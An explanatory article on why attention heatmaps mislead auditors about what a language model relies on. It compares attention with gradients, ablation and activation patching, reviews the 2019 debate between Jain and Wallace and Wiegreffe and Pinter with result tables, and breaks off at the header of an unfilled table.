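# Why attention weights mislead auditors about what information a model uses

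## What an attention weight measures and what an auditor wants to know

A language model is a computer program that reads a text and predicts what comes next. Almost all current ones are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). Transformers pass information from one word to another through attention, an operation that gives each word a numerical weight. Software can display these weights as a heatmap over the text, with darker colours for higher weights. Auditors, the people who check what a model bases its decisions on, often read the darkest words as the ones that decided the answer. A bank's auditor may want to know whether a credit model relied on an applicant's address, and a court may want to know whether a summary rests on the evidence it cites. An attention weight measures something narrower than how much the answer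 depended on a word.

### From text to attention weights

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them, so the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

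A layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, and an attention part, which is the only part that carries information between positions. Auditors therefore have good reason to look at attention. If a word at the start of a contract affects the token the model writes at the end, that effect has passed through attention in at least one layer.

The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel, eight per layer in the original transformer. Each head has its own learned matrices, with which it computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. The query at position i and the key at position j determine how strongly i draws on j. The value vector at j is the content that i then receives. Writing d for the number of entries in a query or key, the head computes a score for each pair of positions,

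sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

turns the scores of position i into attention weights with the softmax function,

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ),

and adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

A last matrix converts rᵢ to the full length of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, as in the original transformer, undivided scores would typically differ by 8 or more, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on a single position.

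Suppose a head computes scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head's output is about (0.76, 0.33). Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, because only the differences between scores matter. A weight of 0.67 therefore means that one token matched the query better than the others did, though all three may have matched it poorly. The weights must also sum to 1 even when no token is useful to the head, which is part of the reason why attention concentrates on tokens that carry little information.

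Models that write text add a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so position i draws only on positions 1 to i. During training the model predicts every next token of a text at once, and without the mask it could copy the token it has to predict. Masking the third token in the example raises the weights on the first two to 0.73 and 0.27, even though their scores don't change. On a heatmap of a whole text, the mask leaves a triangle, because every position can attend to the first token but only the last position can attend to the last token.

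This is still the standard formula. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as the most widely adopted form of attention, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats each row of weights as a probability vector over the tokens that a position reads from. A model with 50 layers of 32 heads produces 1,600 triangular grids of weights for one text, and at a thousand tokens each grid holds half a million weights. Whoever makes a heatmap chooses which of these weights to show or average.

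### Three questions in one heatmap

Attention weights show which positions a head attended to, but not what information it moved from them or whether that information changed the answer. Someone reading a heatmap can easily confuse these three things.

The algebra shows why the second question is a separate one. Combine the matrix that makes the value vectors and the head's last matrix into a single matrix W, and write xⱼ for the residual stream at position j. What the head adds at position i is then

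Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W xⱼ.

The head computes the weights aᵢⱼ from queries and keys, without using W. Elhage and colleagues call the choice of tokens to read from "completely separable" from what the head reads there and how it writes it. They often observed heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, and others that copy the word itself. Two such heads could produce identical heatmaps over the word "nurses" while one copies that it is plural and the other copies the profession. The vector xⱼ also contains information that earlier layers added from other positions, and models even store information about a whole stretch of text at a comma or full stop.

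The model's answer depends on many additions to the residual stream, and a head's output is only one of them. Later layers may build on that output, leave it unused or remove it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons only delete what others have written. An attention heatmap also omits the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues did find that in very small attention-only models, heads that act in isolation are straightforward to interpret from their attention patterns. This reading becomes unreliable when heads feed one another, as they do in any model with several layers.

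An experiment at the AI company Anthropic illustrates the difference between knowing where a model attends and explaining its output. Researchers there gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and breaks off in the next sentence, just after the word "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) could trace this output to attention on the first "Sally", but they call that finding "not a useful explanation" because it doesn't show why the heads picked that token. When they examined the attention scores, they found that the keys at "Sally" contained a component representing the name of an aunt or uncle. They removed this component from the keys of a selected group of heads, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads in the model, and left the processing of the rest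 of the text unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

That result supports a claim about use in a way that no heatmap can, because it comes from an intervention. In the sense that matters to an auditor, a model uses a piece of information if changing or removing that information would change the output. This definition applies to the information itself, not to its position in the input. If a contract states a deadline twice, deleting one mention may leave the answer unchanged even though the answer depends on the deadline. To apply the definition, the auditor must also specify what replaces the missing information, and whether a shift in probability counts as a change or only a different answer does.

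### Gradients, ablation and patching

Gradient attribution is the approximation to such a test that takes the least compute, because one backward pass through the model covers the whole text. The auditor computes how fast the output, such as the probability of the answer, changes when the vector of an input token changes slightly, and turns this into an attribution score for each token. But a gradient describes tiny changes, and removing a word is a large one, so the two can give different results. In the softmax, for example, an attention weight a changes with its own attention score at the rate a(1 − a), which is 0.22 for a weight of 0.67 but only 0.01 for a weight of 0.99. Elhage and colleagues point out that when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the gradient through its key is close to zero, so the method gives a low attribution score to information that determined where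 the head attended. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input, so it does not depend on the slope at one point.

In ablation, the auditor deletes a token, sets a head's output to zero or cuts a connection, then runs the model again and compares the outputs. This is closer to the definition of use than a gradient is, because it carries out the removal, but it requires a separate run for each part tested. Text with missing tokens may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for reasons that have little to do with the missing content. Ablation may also miss information the model uses. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a head in a later layer takes over. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they were not editing, they needed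 fewer than half as many edited heads for the same effect. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weaker evidence than one that changes the answer.

With activation patching, the auditor replaces an internal vector instead of deleting it. For example, the auditor runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and saves the vector at one position and layer, then runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" with the saved vector in place of the original. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the vector carried the information that distinguishes the two texts. Because the substitute comes from a real run, it is less likely than a vector of zeros to disrupt the model. The test can only detect information that differs between the two texts, so a pair that differs only in the monument can't show whether the model registers the language of the question.

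### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

All three methods aim at faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's output. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation may have either property without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but misrepresents the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

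People cannot tell by looking at a heatmap whether it reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Two popular evaluations, asking people whether the highlights make sense and measuring whether the highlights help them, therefore cannot show whether a heatmap is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject comparison with human-written explanations, because it rewards a method for showing what the model should have done. They would treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered and test it. If the claim is right, the output should change when the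 marked words are erased and stay the same when only those words are kept. Attention weights need the same test, even though they are part of the model.

They do not expect any method to pass such tests everywhere. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes and must leave something out, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They consider it more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. Plausibility may still be some evidence of faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used activation patching to score the faithfulness of explanations that language models write about their own answers, and found that more plausible explanations tended to score higher on two datasets. The paper warns that its sample was small, and GPT-4o, another language model, judged plausibility. Even if the tendency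 holds across models, an auditor could not conclude from it that a particular explanation is faithful.

### Attention as explanation in current practice

Researchers have read attention as explanation since 2017, when Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer. They remarked that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and printed examples of heads that seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews 55 publications from 2020 to early 2024 on explaining attention-based models, most of which combine several kinds of input such as text and images. Attention was the most common basis for explanation, used in 34.6% of the papers that applied an explanation method, although researchers have disputed its validity since 2019. Some of these papers used only the last layer, others averaged over heads, and several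 did not report how they combined the weights. One describes a system that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries and justifies them by "top attention scores", but it does not specify how the scores are calculated or evaluate the result.

Researchers mostly evaluated explanations by looking at examples and judging whether they made sense, which checks plausibility. The review's faithfulness figures also need careful reading, because Kibria and colleagues include scores for how many words an explanation shares with a human reference text. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, those scores measure plausibility too.

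Newer work tends to use attention as one part of a larger method. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, acknowledge that attention weights "do not directly determine model outputs". They multiply each weight by its gradient where the gradient is positive and average over layers and heads. They then divide the total among the tokens using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. They note that the resulting scores describe the model only as well as this simplified game does.

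Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, are unusual in testing their highlights by deletion. Their system reads the description of a court case and predicts which sections of the Indian Penal Code, or which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, are relevant. A small language model first turns each sentence into a vector, independently of the others. For each statute, three attention heads then compare the sentences with the statute's wording, and a classifier uses the resulting weighted averages to decide whether the statute is relevant. The system presents the sentence with the highest weight in each head as its explanation. The explanation therefore contains at most three sentences, while the test cases average 57 sentences in the Indian data and 72 in the European data.

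| Test of the highlighted sentences | Indian cases (59,087 predictions) | European Court of Human Rights (1,657 predictions) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them: the system drops the statute | 43.0% | 12.2% |
| Keep only them: the system still predicts the statute | 70.9% | 90.2% |

The highlighted sentences were usually sufficient for the prediction but usually not necessary. Pawar and colleagues suspect that the European case descriptions, being long and repetitive, contain the decisive facts more than once, as in the example of the deadline stated twice. If so, a lawyer who took the highlights as the grounds for the prediction would be right about the kind of fact involved but wrong to think the prediction depended on those particular sentences. Pawar and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen sentences, so it is hard to tell how much credit attention deserves. The model's design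 also suits attention unusually well. Its single attention layer works on sentences that have not yet exchanged any information, so each weight applies to the content of one sentence only. This isn't guaranteed in a language model with dozens of layers.

Pawar and colleagues also needed to be certain that the system did not use the numbers of the statutes it was supposed to predict, which many of the case descriptions mention. Attention weights could not have given them that certainty. The researchers masked every numeral in the text.

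## Whether attention agrees with gradients and word removal

In 2019 two research groups independently tested whether attention weights identify the inputs that determine a model's output. Both used text classifiers that are small by current standards. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises the debate that followed and notes that it mostly concerned classifiers with a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions. These classifiers usually have one attention layer with one weight per word, so nobody has to choose among hundreds of heatmaps or decide how to average them.

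### Jain and Wallace's correlations

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a model's outputs, words with high attention weights should also score high on other measures of importance. They trained models on twelve tasks. Seven required a yes-or-no classification, such as whether a film review is positive or whether a hospital discharge summary concerns a diabetic patient. Four involved answering questions, one about CNN news articles and three about short artificial stories (bAbI) in which the answer depends on one, two or three facts. In the last, SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

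In each model an encoder turns every word t into a hidden vector hₜ, and attention gives that vector a weight αₜ. The last layer, with parameters θ and an output function σ, computes the output from the weighted sum:

ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ).

Jain and Wallace mainly compared two encoders. The BiLSTM computes each hidden vector hₜ from the whole text. Their "average" encoder computes hₜ from word t alone, so information from different words is not combined until attention sums the vectors.

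They compared attention with two other measures of each word's importance. One was the gradient of the output with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time and measures how much the output probabilities change. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a correlation between two rankings that equals the share of word pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

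| Task | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Tweets on drug side effects | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| World or business news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
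| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| bAbI, three facts | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

The values are means over test texts, and ranges span the different classes. The BiLSTM tells baseball posts from hockey posts very well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.94, yet for baseball posts its attention and gradients rank a pair of words in the same order only about 54% of the time. In the anaemia task, the correlation was statistically significant for every summary, but the summaries average 2,188 tokens, and at that length even a weak correlation is significant.

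The averaging encoder classified texts about as well as the BiLSTM but was markedly worse at answering questions, so its high correlation of 0.84 on two-fact stories describes a poor model. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) also found modest correlations for a BiLSTM and higher ones for a simple projection encoder, this time on medical records.

### How mixing words lowers the correlation

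Part of the gap between the encoders follows from the algebra. With the averaging encoder, word t affects the output only through its own hidden vector. If the attention weights stay fixed, its gradient is

∂ŷ/∂xₜ = σ′ · αₜ · θ · (∂hₜ/∂xₜ),

where xₜ is the input for word t. The attention weight is a factor of the gradient, so some correlation between them is inevitable. With a BiLSTM, word t affects the hidden vectors at other positions too, and the gradient becomes a sum over all of them:

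∂ŷ/∂xₜ = σ′ · Σₛ αₛ θ · (∂hₛ/∂xₜ).

A word with an attention weight near zero can still have a large gradient, because the hidden vectors at other positions may carry its information. Suppose a model reads "the film was not good" and puts most of its attention on "good". The hidden vector for "good" may already contain the effect of "not". If so, deleting "not" would change the prediction even though its attention weight is low. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing was the main cause of the low correlations.

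A later experiment fits that explanation. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) trained a one-directional LSTM to produce more diverse hidden vectors across positions. The correlation between attention and gradients was about 65% higher on average than in an ordinary LSTM. This was Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves and is less sensitive than Kendall's τ to the order of unimportant words.

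### Removing inputs until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They checked only whether the weights rank the hidden vectors entering the attention layer by importance, so the encoder's mixing of information across words would not count against attention. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1 and ran the last layer again. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink in a way that did not occur in training.

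They trained 24 classifiers on four datasets: questions from Yahoo Answers, sorted into ten topics, and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, sorted by rating. Half of the models applied their final attention layer to sentences and half to individual words. The models used a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder (which mixes each word only with its close neighbours) or no encoder.

When Serrano and Smith removed a single vector, attention weights indicated its importance reasonably well. Removing the vector with the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, and most exceptions were near-ties in weight. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90% of documents. In about 8 to 12%, removing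 the top-weighted sentence changed the decision and removing the random one did not. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because attention in these models is typically spread over ten sentences or fewer. However, if several sentences mention a document's topic, removing one of them may not change the decision.

They then removed vectors one at a time from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared four rankings: random order, attention weight, the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and the product of that gradient and the weight. If d is the model's probability for its chosen class, the product αᵢ · ∂d/∂αᵢ estimates how much d would fall if αᵢ went to zero, ignoring the rescaling. The gradient adds the hidden vector's effect on the decision, which the weight leaves out.

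Attention was usually better than random order at finding the set of inputs that upheld a decision, but often clearly worse than gradients. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention to change the decision in more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Ranking by the product of attention and gradient often did slightly better still. Attention was often better than the gradient alone at finding one influential input. In 14 of all 24 models, removing only the top item by attention changed more decisions than removing only the top item by gradient.

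Even the better rankings sometimes gave unwieldy explanations, because recurrent models with attention over words often didn't change their decision until nearly all the words were removed. Models with convolutional encoders needed far fewer removals, and models without an encoder needed fewer still. In models without an encoder, attention also did about as well as gradients or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing, because a recurrent encoder can spread the evidence from a few words over hundreds of positions. But the models without an encoder were also less accurate, scoring 3 to 6 percentage points below the recurrent models when attention was over words.

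Serrano and Smith used the gradient ranking to find cases in which removing a smaller set would have changed the decision, without assuming that the ranking was correct. Each such case shows that attention missed that set, whether or not gradients are reliable in general. Their test suits tasks with few possible answers, because in a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, almost any removal might change the choice.

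### Where gradients go wrong

Jain and Wallace's result depends more heavily on its yardsticks, which they were careful not to call ground truth. A small example shows how both can fail. Suppose a classifier marks a message as urgent if it contains "fire" or "smoke", and a message contains both. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when the respective word is present and 0 when it is not, and let the output be

f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

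The gradient for "fire" is 1 − x₂, which is 0 because "smoke" is present, and deleting "fire" alone leaves the output at 1. The same holds for "smoke". Gradients and leave-one-out therefore score both words zero, although deleting both changes the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, starting from an empty message, give each word ½. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) use the same kind of either-or function to criticise tests that remove one input at a time.

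Recent work on language models has measured how large such errors get. The gradient score in Jain and Wallace's experiment multiplies each word's vector by its gradient. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), researchers later reinvented this method under the name attribution patching, as a fast estimate of what activation patching would show. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive its error. If M is the model's output score as a function of an internal vector a, and the patch changes a by δ, the true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a) and the gradient estimate is ∇M · δ. They differ by

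½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In the example of the urgent message, deleting both words means δ = (−1, −1). The gradient estimate is 0, the quadratic term is −1, and there is no remainder, so the missing term is the entire effect.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in gradient estimates comes from how later layers respond to a change in a component, and little comes from the component itself. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for only the component's curvature made the estimates worse. To identify unreliable estimates, they propose dividing the size of the quadratic term by the size of the gradient estimate. When this ratio approaches 1, the error may be as large as the estimate and can reverse its sign. Computing the quadratic term takes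 about three times the computation of one backward pass, so an auditor can check which gradient scores to distrust without patching every component.

Gradient estimates are more accurate in some models than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them with activation patching in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the two measures correlated at 0.946. In π0.5, the gradient estimates gave one type of input change the largest positive effect, but patching showed that its effect was negative. *RelP* (2025) also describes gradient methods as unreliable in large networks, where gradients are often noisy.

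Gradients can do worse than attention. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) scored explanation methods by masking the inputs they ranked highest and measuring how well the model still performed, so a lower score is better. On older attention models, input multiplied by gradient beat raw attention, 0.386 to 0.422. On transformers, the gradient method scored 0.560, which was worse than attention at 0.477 and close to a random ranking at 0.581. A method that agreed closely with these gradients on a transformer would have been little better than guessing.

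### Agreement as a test of faithfulness

Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six of them, none based on attention, to an LSTM that classifies news. For each pair of methods, they compared the top 11 words and counted how many appeared in both lists at the same rank. For most pairs, this was under 10%. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said they often met such disagreements. In a separate survey, respondents were asked how they resolve them, and in 86% of the responses they either described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they had no rule.

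In text summarisation, attention has even shown relatively high agreement with other methods. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found a rank correlation of 0.44 between attention and Grad-SHAP, a gradient-based method. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input, had a correlation of only 0.17 with Grad-SHAP.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) used this to argue against the whole approach in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. They repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison with five newer attribution methods, on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. DistilBERT has several attention layers, so they used attention rollout, which combines successive layers' weights to estimate how much of each input token reaches the last layer. The table gives Kendall's τ for two of their five datasets. DeepLIFT, like integrated gradients, compares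 the input with a neutral reference, and Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients.

| Methods compared | BiLSTM, film reviews (SST-2) | DistilBERT, film reviews (SST-2) | BiLSTM, sentence pairs (SNLI) | DistilBERT, sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
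| Integrated gradients and LIME | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

On the film reviews, the other methods largely agree with each other in the BiLSTM and attention is the outlier, which seems to count against attention. In DistilBERT, only methods that share much of their computation still agree, and only moderately. The correlation between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT falls from 0.87 to 0.05, as low as the correlation between integrated gradients and attention. Neely and colleagues conclude that a method's disagreement with the others does not count as a failure, because no standard exists to judge it against.

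They also object that rankings can differ even when heatmaps look alike. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", most methods highlighted roughly the same words, yet the average τ between their rankings was 0.01. They add that there may be no single correct ranking. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain why in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Every attribution method has to define what it means for a word to be absent, or what to compare the input with, and methods that define this differently measure different things.

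The objection about rankings also applies to Jain and Wallace's figures, because τ counts every pair of words equally. Their film reviews average 179 words, which makes 15,931 pairs. If attention and leave-one-out agreed on the three most important words and ordered the rest at random, τ would be only about 0.03. Jain and Wallace acknowledged the problem but replied that unimportant words should add as much noise to the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. In their BiLSTMs, gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed much better with each other than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. This is a good reply for the BiLSTM, where attribution methods tend to agree on simple tasks, but a weak one for a transformer like DistilBERT, where they don't.

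A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore shows fairly directly that attention does not rank words by the effect of deleting each one. An auditor who wants to know that effect should delete the words and run the model again. A low correlation with gradients shows only that the two scores differ, and either may be at fault. Neither result shows that the model ignored the word with the highest weight, or that attention is uninformative about everything. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) measured how much the hidden vectors at each attention rank reveal about the model's output. For BiLSTMs with the type of attention in Jain and Wallace's main results, this measure correlated with the weights at 0.92 on average, though less on question answering and sentence pairs. The two findings are compatible because this measure concerns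 hidden vectors across a whole test set, whereas Jain and Wallace compared individual words in individual texts.

High agreement between attribution methods does not prove that they are faithful either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies three attribution methods to a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal vectors. The three formulas are identical for such a probe, so their rankings correlate perfectly whatever the language model does with those vectors. The study therefore tests faithfulness separately, by changing the model's internal features and measuring the change in its output.

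Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, that check would test the explanations' plausibility but not their faithfulness to the model's reasoning.

### Tests with a known answer

Zhou and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew what the model had to use, so they didn't need another measure to compare attention against. They took beer reviews and assigned each a positive or negative label at random, so nothing in the text could predict it. Then they changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A BiLSTM with attention learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

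An auditor would not have learned from those heatmaps what the model relied on. The result confirms, without using gradients, that high weights need not fall on the words that decide the output. It doesn't prove that the attention layer missed the information, because a BiLSTM can carry the identity of an article to neighbouring positions, where the model could read it.

The weights also varied between training runs. In another version of the dataset, only the articles in the first half of each review predicted the label, and they made up 4.1% of the words. Over 11 runs, these articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. One model attended to them almost exclusively, while others gave them hardly more attention per word than the rest of the review. All 11 models exceeded 97% accuracy.

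Attribution methods other than attention also failed a similar test. Zhou and colleagues tested five, including gradients and LIME, on image classifiers that had to rely on an artefact such as a watermark. None consistently placed its scores on the artefact. The best, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, gave 69% of its total score to regions that covered 40% of the image on average. The researchers advise developers to test an attribution method on a model that is certain to use a known feature before applying it to the model they want to understand.

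## Whether different attention can give the same answer

Jain and Wallace also tested attention without using a second measure of importance. They reasoned that if a heatmap explains an answer, attention to other words should have produced a different one. If very different weights produce the same answer, neither set explains it better than the other, and an auditor has no reason to prefer the set the model computed.

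Jain and Wallace give the example of a film review containing the words "what a waste of time". A BiLSTM gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with high attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised words such as "was" instead. When they substituted these weights and changed nothing else, the model still returned 0.01.

### A case with three tokens

Suppose a head reads from three tokens whose value vectors have a single entry each: 0, 1 and 2. With weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5), its output is

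0.5 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1,

and with weights of (0, 1, 0) it is

0 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1.

A heatmap of the first weights marks the two outer tokens, and a heatmap of the second marks only the middle one. Later layers receive the same number in both cases, so the model's answer is the same.

There are infinitely many other solutions. The weights must satisfy a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1 and a₂ + 2a₃ = 1, which gives a₃ = a₁ and a₂ = 1 − 2a₁, so any a₁ from 0 to 0.5 works. An output of 0, however, is possible only with weights of (1, 0, 0), because any weight on the other two tokens would raise the output.

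The longer a text is, the more ways its attention weights can vary without changing the model's answer. In the best-known reply to Jain and Wallace, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) note that a yes-or-no classifier reduces a text to a single number, while the average IMDB film review has 179 tokens. Keeping that number and the sum of the weights fixed imposes only two equations, so the weights can still vary in 177 dimensions, as long as none becomes negative.

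### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace first randomly shuffled the attention weights within each text 100 times, leaving the hidden vectors unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output. For a yes-or-no task, this is the change in the predicted probability. It was 0.006 for the "waste of time" review. Across the tasks, they found many texts in which shuffling made little difference even though one word had a very high weight.

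They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged. To compare two sets of weights α and β, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(α, β) = ½ Σⱼ αⱼ ln(αⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ βⱼ ln(βⱼ/mⱼ), where mⱼ = (αⱼ + βⱼ)/2.

The divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when no token has weight in both sets, as with the two heatmaps in the three-token example. For each text, Jain and Wallace used an optimisation procedure to search for weights that maximised this divergence while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering. They call the resulting weights adversarial attention. The divergence often came close to its maximum, and the search was only slightly harder when a token's original weight was very high.

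The main exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only alternative weights that were fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these summaries are near-certain signs of the disease, so the prediction fails without attention to them.

They acknowledge that the model's own attention layer might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that a prediction may have several good explanations. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes from their experiments only that observing one attention pattern does not prove that the pattern was necessary.

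### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlation results convincing but reject the argument from alternative weights. They write that attention is "not a primitive", since the attention layer computes the weights from the hidden vectors and is trained together with the other layers. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they did not show that any model would produce such weights by itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests that take the whole model into account and apply them to LSTM classifiers for yes-or-no tasks.

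They first checked whether the classifiers need attention by training them with equal weights on every word. In the two news tasks, F1 fell only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 for distinguishing world from business news and from 0.942 to 0.934 for distinguishing baseball from hockey posts. They dropped both tasks because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The table gives F1 scores for the other four tasks. Its last four rows are for a simpler classifier that processes each word separately.

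| Classifier and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences (SST) | Full film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, normal attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, trained to attend differently | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
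| Word by word, weights from the normal LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word, weights from the LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Other tasks depend on attention far more. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent models with equal attention weights and also altered the attention weights of normally trained models. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers for each task except translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

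| Task | Normal score | Equal weights in training and use | Equal weights only in use | Shuffled weights only in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
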